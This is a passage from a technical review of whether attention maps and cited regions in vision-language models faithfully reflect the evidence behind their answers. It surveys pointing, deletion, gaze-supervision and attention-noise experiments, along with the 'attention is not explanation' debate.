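An AUC of 0.38 means the cell the model pointed to usually had less attention than a random cell. The researchers attribute this to attention sinks, which hold so much of the weight that the map's centre barely moves when the object does. Sinks can explain the weak correlation and the low NSS, but they don't explain the AUC well, because each sink counts as just one cell that outranks the object. On a 16-by-12 grid, five sinks on an otherwise random map would lower the AUC from 0.50 to 0.49.

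The bias towards the image border that Berger and colleagues found in four VLMs would fit the result better. Cells along the edge received 1.18 to 1.50 times their proportional share of attention, and the cell with the most attention was always in a corner. Annotated regions covered edge cells only about half as often as they would if spread evenly. If every edge cell on a 16-by-12 grid received more attention than every inner cell, with the order otherwise random, an object away from the edge would score about 0.36. Real maps are less regular, and Berger and colleagues did not study the 4B model, so this explanation is still a guess.

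The choice of layer also casts doubt on the paper's statement that attention is at or below chance even at its best layer. The researchers tried all 36 layers on 200 of the 800 descriptions, an overlap that can only favour attention, and chose layer 15. They cannot have chosen it by AUC, since the last layer scores higher. The choice is more consistent with selection by the correlation of positions, so some other layer might have an AUC above 0.5. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the best layer reached an AUC of 0.634, compared with 0.823 for the strip map, so the below-chance result does not extend to a larger model of the same family.

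Using one layer for every image probably understates agreement as well. Wu and colleagues found that attention to the annotated region in Qwen3-VL-4B peaked most often at layer 22, but for only 18.2% of questions. Averaging a layer's heads into one map also hides the few localization heads. *AnswerMap* tried selecting such heads separately for each example and found nothing better than noise. This is unsurprising, since selecting them image by image had also worked much worse for the method's inventors.

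The attention baselines also don't use the generated reply, so they exclude the model's attention as it writes the coordinates. A fairer test of whether attention and pointing agree would include the visual retrieval heads, which Park and colleagues identified at that stage.

### Removing what the map marks

In its second test, *AnswerMap* took questions that the model had answered correctly, greyed out the eight highest-valued of a map's 64 cells, and asked them again. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

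| Cells removed | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Strip map | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Gradient relevancy | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Random cells | 8.2 | 4.5 |

On TextVQA, removing the cells with the most attention changed more than twice as many answers as removing random cells, even though the same layer's attention had scored below chance at the points the model cited. On GQA, removing the cells with the most attention changed fewer answers than removing random cells. The strip map's lead over occlusion is small, and on TextVQA it was less than one percentage point in the three other models tested.

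The two tests use different questions, which limits what they show together. With a referring expression, the answer is a location. In TextVQA and GQA the answers are words, and the researchers did not ask the model to point at its evidence. The strip map therefore agrees with the model's points on referring expressions and marks influential regions on TextVQA and GQA. Neither test checks whether the region a model cites for a worded answer is the region that answer depended on.

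Another experiment used POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in the picture. Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" 4,006 times, and 223 of those answers were wrong. The highest value in the strip map distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.833. The paper's explanation is that the map has nowhere to peak when the object is hallucinated. However, greying out the top cells reversed 69.5% of the wrong answers and 41.0% of the correct ones, while greying out random cells reversed 11.2% and 1.4%. Many wrong answers evidently depended on a particular place in the picture, perhaps on something that resembled the object. If the model had pointed to that place, the map would have agreed with it even though the object was absent.

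### When pointing fails

A model may also locate an object but fail to point to it. Lingshu-7B, a medical VLM, pointed inside the correct box for 46.7% of RefCOCOg descriptions, while the weighted centre of its strip map fell inside the box for 57.7%. The researchers conclude that the model's internal estimate of the location is intact and that pointing limits its accuracy.

Much of this bottleneck is formatting. On 30% of the descriptions, Lingshu-7B's reply contained no parseable coordinates, and the researchers counted these as misses. When its points were usable, they were right about two thirds of the time (46.7 out of 70). That is better than the map's overall rate, although those may have been the easier descriptions. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 94.5% with its points and only 67.5% with the strip map. The weighted centre of its attention map scored 40.0%, no better than always choosing the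 middle of the image (40.5%).

The researchers also gave Qwen3-VL-4B a close-up of the region its strip map marked. Accuracy on 500 TextVQA questions rose from 91.6% to 92.4%, while a random close-up lowered it to 89.0%. The abstract says the marked close-up fixed half of the model's wrong answers. It did fix 21 of 42, but it also made about 17 right answers wrong. The net gain is four questions, which could easily be chance. The model answered 17 more questions correctly with the marked close-up than with the random one, which is better evidence that the map finds something useful.

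### The right region and the wrong words

A model can also cite a region in words, by naming the object it is talking about. *SPD-Faith Bench* tests this with pairs of nearly identical photographs, in which the researchers have recoloured, removed or moved one or more objects. They compare the attention map with a token activation map, which shows how strongly each image token supports a particular word. For word $y$ and image token $j$, its value is

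$$A_j(y) = h_j \cdot w_y$$

where $h_j$ is the token's vector in the last layer and $w_y$ holds the output layer's weights for the word.

In one example, the attention map highlights food that differs between the two photographs, but the model describes the photographs as identical. In another, the model mentions a "purple" bus, and the activation map for that word is scattered over the image. The paper treats the first kind of case as definitive proof that the model ignored valid visual signals. However, it presents only a handful of chosen examples and does not count how often this happens. Attention on the food also does not show that the model registered the difference.

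The benchmark's scores do not involve attention, so they cannot supply the missing count, though they are sometimes read that way. GLM-4.5V correctly reported a difference in 92.5% of pairs with several changes, but only 58.3% of the differences it described were real. Every pair in this set differs, so a model inclined to answer "different" would do well on the first score even if it detected no changes. Replies also depended on how the question was phrased. On the hardest pairs with a single change, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 22.8% of cases, for example by agreeing both that the photographs were the same and that they were different. The regions a model cites when asked to point at the evidence could depend just as much on the wording of the request.

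*Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) measures attention on 159 items from GQA. Each item inserts a false statement into the model's reasoning, often that something is blue, and the model either recovers or adopts the statement. In MiMo-VL-7B, the attention density inside the object's box was 3.81 times that of the rest of the image when the model recovered and 3.93 times when it did not. The examples in *SPD-Faith Bench* suggest the same pattern. InternVL3.5-8B, however, attended less to the object when it adopted the false statement (1.54 times) than when it recovered (3.06 times).

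### Boxes inside a chain of reasoning

Some newer models output bounding boxes as they reason, before answering. These models would be the best ones for comparing cited regions with attention, because both come from the same reply, but studies that make this comparison are hard to find.

Wu and colleagues come closest to making this comparison. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B a tool that enlarges any region for which the model writes a box, and ran it on the V\* benchmark. They analyzed only the cases where the answer was wrong and the model's box had an IoU below 0.1 with the true box. On average, the true region received more attention than the region in the model's box in the middle layers, but less in the late layers. They saw the same pattern in Pixel Reasoner, another model that zooms, and infer that the models find the object first and then drift away from it while writing the coordinates.

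The late drift may not come before the wrong coordinates. Each layer's figure averages the attention of all text tokens, from the question to the end of the reasoning, and words written after the box may attend to the place the box names. The drift could therefore be a consequence of the wrong coordinates as well as their cause. The researchers also describe averaging over so many tokens as noisy. When they later used attention to place crops, reading it from all the generated text gave 84.3% accuracy on V\*, compared with 92.1% for a short phrase describing what to look for. The comparison also covers at most about 14% of the benchmark, because Qwen3-VL-8B with the tool answers 86.4% of the questions correctly.

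Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, trained models to include boxes in their reasoning without enlarging any part of the image. The reward depends on the answer, the format and, for counting questions, the number of boxes, but not on where the boxes are. In the paper's opening example, a model counts eggs in a nest by writing six same-sized boxes in a single row. The eggs could lie like that, but a language model could also produce such a row by continuing a pattern of numbers.

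To test whether the boxes matter, Fan and colleagues deleted them from the first part of the reasoning and had the model continue. Over the next 50 tokens, average attention to the image was lower than with the boxes in place. This suggests that writing a box makes the model draw more on the image afterwards. The measurement covers the whole image, so it does not show whether the model draws on the area inside the box.

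*From Illusion to Intention* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's answer can be only loosely connected to the region it cites, though the paper did not measure attention. DeepEyes, a model that zooms into regions it selects, answered 89.1% of V\* questions correctly, but its region accuracy was only 57%. If both figures are percentages of questions, DeepEyes answered at least 32% of the questions correctly despite selecting a wrong region. It still had the full image, so it could ignore a useless close-up.

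### What agreement and disagreement would show

Suppose a model answers "three" to the question about the stripes, then points to the left shoe when asked for its evidence, and its attention map also peaks there. To point, the model only has to find the shoe named in the question, which is much easier than counting stripes. The attention map may reflect the same easy step. If so, the two agree because both locate the subject of the question, and the number may still have come from memory. Removing the cited region from the image helps to distinguish whether the model counted the stripes or remembered the number.

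| | Removing the cited region changes the answer | Removing it changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Map and cited region agree** | The model probably used the region | Both may have found the subject while the answer came from elsewhere |
| **They disagree** | The map probably missed something the model used | The model may have cited a region it did not use, or the evidence may appear twice |

A model's attention can also match the regions it cites because of how the model was trained. *v1* (2025) derives boxes from the attention of Qwen2.5-VL and uses them to annotate data. A model that learns to cite these boxes will tend to match Qwen2.5-VL's attention because the labels came from it. Similarly, when Berger and colleagues rewarded a model for attending to the objects it mentions, the model mostly learned to write shorter steps that mention larger regions, which are easier for an attention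 map to hit.

Without an intervention, disagreement between attention and the cited region is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the model cites evidence after the fact, that it got a digit of the coordinates wrong, or that the researcher read the wrong layer. *AnswerMap* shows how much the choice of layer can matter, since its attention maps for two models of the same family score above chance for one and below chance for the other. Neither *AnswerMap* nor the studies of boxes in reasoning report a cited region, an attention map and a deletion result for each answer on a single set of questions, which is what the table above requires.

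## Training models to look where people look

Deleting a region shows whether one answer depended on it. To test whether attention to the evidence makes a model more accurate in general, researchers can add a term to the training objective that rewards agreement with human attention, then check whether accuracy rises. If attention to the evidence causes the improvement, the same term should not help when it steers the model towards irrelevant parts of the image. Most researchers have run the first test but not this control.

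### Supervising attention weights

*Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* used its network for predicting human attention to make maps for all of VQA v2. This successor to the original VQA dataset pairs each question with two similar pictures that have different answers. The paper then trained a VQA network on the sum of the usual answer loss and the squared difference between the network's attention map and the predicted human map.

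Accuracy rose from 61.55% to 61.66% for a version with one attention map, and from 61.84% to 61.99% for a version with two. The paper concludes that the regions people focus on help networks to answer. But it doesn't report the variation between training runs or results for a version trained on random maps, so gains this small could come from chance or simply from adding an extra loss.

The equations suggest another reason for the small gains. The network computes its answer from its original attention maps, but the extra loss applies to a new map that a small added module derives from them. The module could learn to produce human-like maps while the original maps, and therefore the answers, changed little.

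In *Multimodal Integration of Human-Like Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Sood, Kögel and colleagues built human attention into the network instead of rewarding it. Their network, MULAN, multiplies its attention scores by the predictions of two models of human attention, one for images and one for text. Accuracy on VQA v2 was 73.65% without these predictions, 73.67% with only the image predictions, 73.77% with only the text predictions and 73.98% with both. The image model predicts where people look during three seconds of viewing and does not use the question, which may be why it added so little.

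Sood and colleagues also tried six other placements of the predictions within the network, and four scored below 73.65%. They compared the placements on the same test set they used for their reported results, so the best result may be partly due to luck. They did not try random maps or test whether the answers depended on the regions the predictions marked.

### Supervising influence on the answer

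A network can do well on VQA v2 partly by learning which answers are common. VQA-CP v2 regroups the questions so that the common answers differ between training and test. For example, the usual answer to questions about sports may be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. Researchers expected a network that relied on the image to do better on this test than one that used memorised answers.

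Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, supervised the influence of each image region on the answer. Their method, HINT, fine-tunes UpDn, a network that attends to objects proposed by a detector. It ranks the objects by how much people sharpened them in VQA-HAT. It also gives each object $r$ an importance $\alpha_r$, the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that represent the object. The loss is

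$$\mathcal L = \sum_{(r',r)\in\mathcal S}\left|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r\right| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

where $\mathcal S$ contains the pairs of objects that the network and people rank in opposite orders, $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for the answer, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Suppose people sharpened the left shoe more than the lawn, but the network's importance is 0.2 for the shoe and 0.5 for the lawn. This pair adds 0.3 to the loss.

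With human maps for about 6% of the data, HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 39.5% to 46.7%. When the researchers applied the same ranking loss to UpDn's attention weights, accuracy was 39.4%. They explain that the layers after the attention step may not use what attention selects. As evidence, they masked objects one at a time and found that the effect on the answer's score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

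An important object can also push a network towards a wrong answer. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) describes a picture of a man eating a banana. UpDn focuses on the banana but answers "hot dog", a common answer in training. The paper's method adds two losses. One penalises the network if any object outside a set of important ones influences the correct answer more than the set's most influential object does. The other reduces the influence of the set's most influential object on wrong answers that the network ranks above the correct one.

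Self-critical reasoning reached 49.5% accuracy on VQA-CP v2 when the important objects came from written human explanations, and 49.2% when they came from VQA-HAT. But it reached 48.5% when software picked objects named in the question and answer. Human explanations therefore accounted for about one point of a ten-point gain. Most of the improvement was on yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.7% to 72.4%. Accuracy fell from 11.9% to 10.9% on counting questions, which should depend heavily on finding the right objects.

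### Irrelevant and random regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran the missing controls. They trained UpDn with HINT and with self-critical reasoning (SCR), using four sets of importance scores. One set came from people. For the irrelevant set, they subtracted each human score from 1, so that the least important objects became the most important. The other two sets were random, one fixed and one changing on every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

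| Importance scores | HINT, VQA-CP v2 | SCR, VQA-CP v2 | HINT, VQA v2 | SCR, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CP v2, the networks improved as much when trained with irrelevant or random regions as with the regions people chose. The differences between the versions of each method were not statistically significant (p ≥ 0.3). A network trained on human scores and one trained on the other scores were either both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

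Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularization, meaning anything that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. "No" is a more common answer than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set, so anything that makes a model answer "no" less often will raise the test score. To check this explanation, they replaced the importance scores with a loss that contains no information about the image and pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training data raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 to 48.9%.

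Training on human scores made HINT's gradients more human-like. Their rank correlation with human attention was 0.10, compared with 0.01 for UpDn alone, about 0.05 after training on random scores and roughly zero after training on irrelevant ones. But accuracy rose no more than it did with random or irrelevant scores. A correlation of 0.10 is still very low, and for 70% of HINT's correct answers, the most influential object was not among the three that people ranked highest. The experiment shows that better agreement did not produce HINT's accuracy gain, but it cannot show what much closer agreement would do.

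The overall scores also hide a difference between question types. With SCR, fixed random scores did better than human ones on yes/no questions (74.7% against 70.3%) but worse on questions that were neither yes/no nor counting (45.1% against 48.0%). UpDn alone scored 47.2% on this last group. Relevant regions may have helped slightly on these questions, where a bias towards "yes" or "no" plays no part.

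### Whether the training and tests were fair

UpDn takes a list of detected objects as input rather than the image itself. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that this list contained everything relevant for only 30% of their GQA training questions. If the detector mistakes a cow for something else, training the network to rely on that object trains it to use incorrect information. Matching objects to the annotations by location alone marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, compared with 2.6 when content also had to match.

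They added missing objects to the training data and fixed wrong labels, then tested networks on questions for which the detector had found all the evidence. The answers to these questions were distributed differently from those in training. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with UpDn trained on the same data without the method. VisFIS is a later method that combines several losses.

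| Method | Original data | Corrected data, matched by location | Corrected data, matched by location and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised attention weights | −0.67 | +1.45 | +3.63 |
| HINT | −1.09 | +0.89 | +1.63 |
| SCR | +0.21 | +1.38 | +1.80 |
| VisFIS | +1.68 | +3.86 | +6.30 |

All four methods gained more when the guidance was more accurate, which would not be expected if the gains came only from regularization. Even supervising the attention weights helped, although Selvaraju and colleagues had found it ineffective. Matching by content also changed the strength of the signal, because it replaced graded importance scores with all-or-nothing ones, so the comparison cannot fully replace training on random regions. The comparison may also matter less for current VLMs, which process image patches and do not depend on a detector's list.

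Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 may also be a poor measure of whether a network uses the evidence. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, argue that in an ideal test a network could answer correctly only by relying on the relevant objects. When they measured this reliance for each question, about 72% of UpDn's correct answers on VQA-CP v2 failed the requirement, as did two thirds on a similar regrouping of GQA. This supports Shrestha and colleagues' warning against treating high scores as proof of proper grounding. It also weakens their null result, since a test that networks can pass without using the evidence may not reveal the benefit of using it.

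### Gaze on charts

Training on human gaze produced clearer gains in a study of current VLMs. For *ChartGaze* (Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues, 2025), 32 students answered yes/no questions about charts while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The researchers collected 4,638 gaze maps for 1,620 charts, of which they used 80% for training. They averaged the model's attention over text tokens, heads and the first few layers to get a single map. They then added a loss for the squared difference between this map and the gaze map, with more weight on places where people looked more.

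The table compares ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions with fine-tuning that includes the gaze loss. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA 450M | 62.58 → 63.77 | −0.05 → 0.39 |
| InternVL2 4B | 63.91 → 65.45 | −0.03 → 0.40 |
| InternVL2 8B | 65.36 → 67.92 | −0.02 → 0.42 |
| ChartGemma 3B | 72.49 → 72.67 | 0.09 → 0.44 |

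Accuracy rose by up to 2.56 points. With only a quarter of the training data, InternVL2 8B gained 3.86 points. ChartGemma's accuracy hardly changed, although its attention map came to match gaze as well as the other models' maps did. Salamatian and colleagues suggest that its earlier training on more than 120,000 charts had already given it an effective but less interpretable pattern of attention.

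They also report that accuracy consistently improves as agreement with human gaze improves, but their comparison of loss functions for TinyLLaVA contradicts this. Three alternative losses raised the correlation with gaze to between 0.19 and 0.34, yet accuracy was between 60.4% and 62.4%, no better than the 62.6% from ordinary fine-tuning. More human-like attention was evidently not enough to improve the answers. The main experiments also did not train models on random gaze maps or on gaze from a different question, so they cannot show how much of the gain depended on where people looked.

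The researchers tested dependence separately from agreement by hiding parts of the charts from InternVL2 8B. The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Change to the chart | Ordinary fine-tuning | With gaze loss |
|---|---|---|
| Blur where people looked | 4.34 | 7.08 |
| Blur everywhere else | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Mask where people looked | 5.22 | 8.00 |
| Mask everywhere else | 2.51 | 4.20 |

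The blurring results suggest that training shifted the model's dependence towards the places people looked at. The masking results give weaker support, because the model became more sensitive to losing either part of the image. Both versions of the model also scored about 60% when the researchers hid the places people had looked at, so the trained model's larger drop partly reflects its higher starting score.

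### Rewarding overlap with boxes

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. A response is rewarded for a correct answer, the right format and the share of its saliency map that falls inside an annotated box. The 8,080 training questions and their boxes come from Visual CoT.

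Unlike raw attention, the saliency map estimates how much each image token directly adds to the score of the word being written, by combining the token's attention weight with its value vector. It also traces attention from the image to the reasoning and from the reasoning to the answer, so it gives more weight to evidence that passes through the written reasoning.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of the map inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%. The same training without the saliency reward reached 25.3%, so more than half of the increase did not require that reward. Including it raised the average score on nine benchmarks by 1.5 points. A version trained with only the saliency reward scored 0.6 points below the full method, which is better than the version rewarded only for correct answers and format. This result is striking if attention to the evidence caused it, but given the HINT results,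 checking that requires a version trained on random boxes, which the reported comparisons do not include.

Gong and colleagues tested their map's faithfulness by deleting the pixels it ranked highest. Deleting 5% of the pixels in a set of photographs lowered the model's score for its original caption to 71% of its normal level, compared with 84% when they selected the pixels using raw attention. But they ran this test on a 3B model before the saliency training, so it does not show whether the maps stayed faithful after they became a training target.

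In a second test, the researchers added noise to the image inside or outside the boxes. They conclude that training made the model depend more on what was inside the boxes and less on what was outside. The published table appears to have its columns out of order, because accuracy as printed rises with more noise. With the columns reordered so that it doesn't, noise inside the boxes at the lower noise level reduced the trained model's accuracy by 16.4 points and the original model's by 10.0, which supports the claim that training made the model depend more on the inside. Noise outside the boxes reduced accuracy by 8.0 points for the trained model and 6.9 for the original, so the results don't support the claim that it came to depend less on the outside.

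*Faithful-MR1* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Flash instead of human annotators to draw boxes around the evidence, given each image, question and correct answer. In the first stage of training, the model being trained processes a special token before it starts to reason, and a loss pushes 80% of that token's attention in the last four layers into the boxes. The second stage hides the boxed regions and finds the words in the response whose probabilities change most. A correct answer gets an extra reward if these words attend to the image more than twice as much as the other words do. This reward counts attention anywhere in the image, and the boxes are used only to find the words.

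Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 48.6% on seven benchmarks after training on the same data without either attention term. The first stage's attention loss raised this to 49.2%, and the second stage's reward raised it to 51.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from rewarding the use of the image at particular words rather than from matching attention maps to boxes. The reported ablations do not include random boxes, which could have shown whether the location of the hidden regions mattered.

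*Faithful-MR1* also measures what it calls faithful use. On 788 geometry and other mathematics problems, Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each response stated the relevant visual facts correctly and then relied on them in its derivation. The trained model used 66.7% of the facts it had stated correctly, compared with 63.3% for the original model. But it correctly stated a smaller share of the relevant facts (61.3% against 65.2%), so both models stated and used about 41% of them. Accuracy still rose from 26.5% to 45.1%, and better use of visual facts, as measured here, can hardly explain that rise. The measure also covers only consistency within the text, not whether the answer depended on the boxed region.

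### When the map fits but the answer does not change

Agreement is a risky training target because a model can satisfy it without changing how it answers. Suppose "three" scores 2 points higher than "four" because of how the question about stripes is worded. Suppose also that one attention head adds 0.1 to the score of "four" for each unit of weight on the left shoe. If training raises that weight from 0.05 to 0.85, the lead shrinks by only 0.08. The heat map now highlights the shoe, but the model still answers "three". The answer loss may train later layers to use the new attention, but the agreement term does not require it.

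Supervising gradients reduces this risk, because a gradient also depends on the later layers. Some risk remains, because a network can learn to rank objects correctly while its highest-scoring answer stays the same. HINT also always computes its ranking for the correct answer, even when the network scores another answer higher.

Once a model has been trained to agree with human attention, a high agreement score mainly shows that the training worked. Testing faithfulness then requires a measure the model wasn't trained on, such as the effect of deleting regions, compared before and after training. To test whether the correct evidence box improves accuracy, a demanding control would be to train on the box for a different question about the same picture. Any advantage of the correct box would then have to come from its relevance to the question.

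Maps trained in this way can also gain people's trust without much change in what the model produces. Selvaraju and colleagues applied HINT to image captioning and showed people the original and trained models' maps for the same words in the same caption. People judged the trained model's map more reasonable in 49.9% of comparisons and the original's in 33.1%. The standard score for caption quality rose from 0.90 to 0.92 on one split of the data and fell by 0.02 on the other.

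## Whether an attention map explains an answer

Someone who presents an attention map as an explanation may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the model needs attention to compute its answers. A stronger claim is that the map shows what a particular answer relied on. The strongest is that a map matching the evidence a person would use shows sound reasoning. An experiment can support the weakest claim without supporting the other two. The debate began in 2019 with text-only models.

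### The dispute over text models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. In most of these networks, a BiLSTM (a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions) turns each word into a vector. A single attention layer then computes a weighted average of the vectors, and the network uses this average to make its prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

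To check for agreement, they ranked words by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when they left the word out. The table gives Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column is for a simpler network in which each word's vector depends only on that word.

| Task | BiLSTM: attention and gradients | BiLSTM: attention and leaving words out | Simpler network: attention and gradients |
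|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews (SST) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Newsgroup posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that require two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement was weak for the BiLSTM because it mixes information between words before the attention step. The weight on "waste" then applies to a vector that also contains information about the rest of the sentence. They concede that irrelevant words may add noise to τ, but noise would have lowered the simpler network's figures too.

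The comparison uses gradients and the effect of leaving words out as standards, although neither is ground truth. *Order in the Court* (2021) argues that explanation methods tend to disagree with one another. A low correlation therefore does not show which method is wrong. Still, gradients and leaving words out agreed with each other more, on average, than either did with attention.

The researchers then kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the weights. In one negative film review, the network gave a large weight to "waste" and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Concentrating the weights on "was" gave the same probability. For many texts, they found weights that differed almost as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. The main exceptions were texts in which a few words determine the prediction, such as the records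 of patients with diabetes.

A small calculation shows why such weights are easy to find. Suppose the score for "negative" is $\sum_i a_i s_i$, where $a_i$ is the weight on word $i$ and $s_i$ is the score its vector would produce alone. If the BiLSTM has spread the same information over "waste" and "was", both might have $s_i = 5$, and any division of the weight between them gives 5. The scores can also differ, because a score of 5 gives a probability of 0.993 and a score of 7 gives 0.999, which count as the same prediction within a tolerance of 0.01. The alternative weights therefore show that several vectors could have supported the prediction, but not that the original weights played no part in it.

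In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the highest attention weight to zero instead of rearranging the weights, then rescaled the others and checked whether the predicted class changed. In one type of network, which typically attends to ten sentences or fewer, 84% to 90% of documents kept their class both when they removed the most attended sentence and when they removed a random one. The remaining sentences may simply have been enough to predict the class, since a question about sport can mention sport several times.

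They also removed items one after another until the class changed. Ordering the items by attention weight often took fewer removals than a random order. But in 10 of 16 networks, ordering them by gradient took fewer removals than ordering them by attention for more than half of the documents. They conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance. The test was also lenient, because it covered only the vectors entering the attention layer, not the original words.

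In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. An attention map can also be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one, so finding another does not refute it.

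"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed tests that treat attention as part of a trained model. One compares learned attention with equal weights for all words. Another trains a network that processes each word on its own, using fixed attention weights from another source, such as a trained BiLSTM. If the BiLSTM's weights improve this network's predictions, they contain information about which words matter. The table gives F1 scores.

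| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Word-by-word, equal weights | Word-by-word, BiLSTM's weights | Word-by-word, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

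On two other datasets of news texts, using equal attention weights lowered the score by less than 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded those datasets. They argue that if a network does not need attention for a task, its attention cannot explain its predictions on that task.

The adversary in the last column is a complete network, trained to reproduce the original's predictions while its attention differs as much as possible from the original's. On IMDb, one adversary had an F1 score of 0.905, although its attention weights diverged from the original's by an average of 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69. The argument against treating such weights as an equally good explanation is that they mostly guide the word-by-word network poorly.

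That case has a gap, because an adversarial BiLSTM could move its information about "waste" into the vector for "was" and then attend to "was". Its weights would be useless to another network but would accurately reflect its own computation. The word-by-word test shows that ordinary attention learns which words tend to matter, but it doesn't show what a given prediction relied on. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves conclude that the answer depends on whether "explanation" means a plausible account or a faithful one, and they advise caution to anyone who wants a single faithful account.

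### What carries over to images

Both sides argued mainly from experiments, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes, so their results may not apply to other kinds of model. The objection about mixing is stronger for VLMs, because image patches exchange information throughout the vision transformer and again in the decoder, whereas the text networks mixed information in one BiLSTM before one attention layer.

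The argument from alternative weights applies less directly to VLMs. A VLM computes new weights in every layer, so changing the map in one layer also changes the queries and keys in all later ones. But alternatives may still be easy to find, for the same reason. Lan and colleagues report that image tokens become more similar to one another in the deeper layers of VLMs. If the tokens carry similar information, moving attention between them will change the output little.

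*Seeing but Not Believing* includes a rough counterpart to the word-by-word test, in which attention maps from a Qwen model improved LLaVA-NeXT's answers. This result has the same limit as the original test, because maps can help a second model without showing what the first one relied on. The comparison with equal weights is the easiest to repeat, since researchers can replace a VLM's learned attention weights with equal ones and check whether it still answers correctly.

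### Noise in place of attention

Xi and colleagues ran such a test on VLM decoders without retraining them. They tried three replacements for the attention scores: the attention map from the last layer of the image encoder, a fixed score for each patch based on its edges and variation in brightness, and random numbers from a normal distribution. They computed each replacement once per input and shared it across the selected layers and heads.

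They ranked the heads in each layer by how much attention each head gives to text, and replaced only those in one band of the ranking. The table shows the settings and the accuracy, in per cent, before and after replacement with noise. VMC-Bench is a collection of multiple-choice questions adapted from 20 datasets.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | POPE | RealWorldQA | MMMU | VMC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
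| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1–27 | 30% | 86.5 → 87.5 | 65.8 → 66.5 | 51.8 → 51.8 | 74.3 → 74.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 18–23 | 60% | 74.4 → 75.0 | 47.7 → 47.6 | 34.1 → 35.2 | 48.7 → 50.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 21–27 | 30% | 86.2 → 87.3 | 56.7 → 59.1 | 41.5 → 41.0 | 66.8 → 67.8 |

Xi and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL 3B and used seven benchmarks in all. Noise raised 24 of the 28 accuracies. Neither noise nor the two fixed patterns lowered any accuracy by more than 0.6 points. They conclude that much of the computation of visual attention is redundant.

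The replacement covered only about 29% of all the decoder's heads in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 11% in LLaVA-1.5 and 8% in LLaVA-OneVision. The next table shows accuracy on VMC-Bench when different heads in the same layers received noise.

| Heads that received noise | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 48.7 | 66.8 |
| The 30% that attend most to text | 70.4 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
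| The next 30% | 74.8 | 49.9 | 67.8 |
| The 30% after that | 74.1 | 48.9 | 67.8 |
| All | 71.0 | 47.1 | 30.1 |

The remaining tenth of heads, which attend least to text and most to the image, received noise only when every other head did, so their effect can't be isolated. Localization heads are probably among them, because the procedure for finding localization heads first discards any that give little attention to the image. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the few heads whose maps researchers have the best reasons to show.

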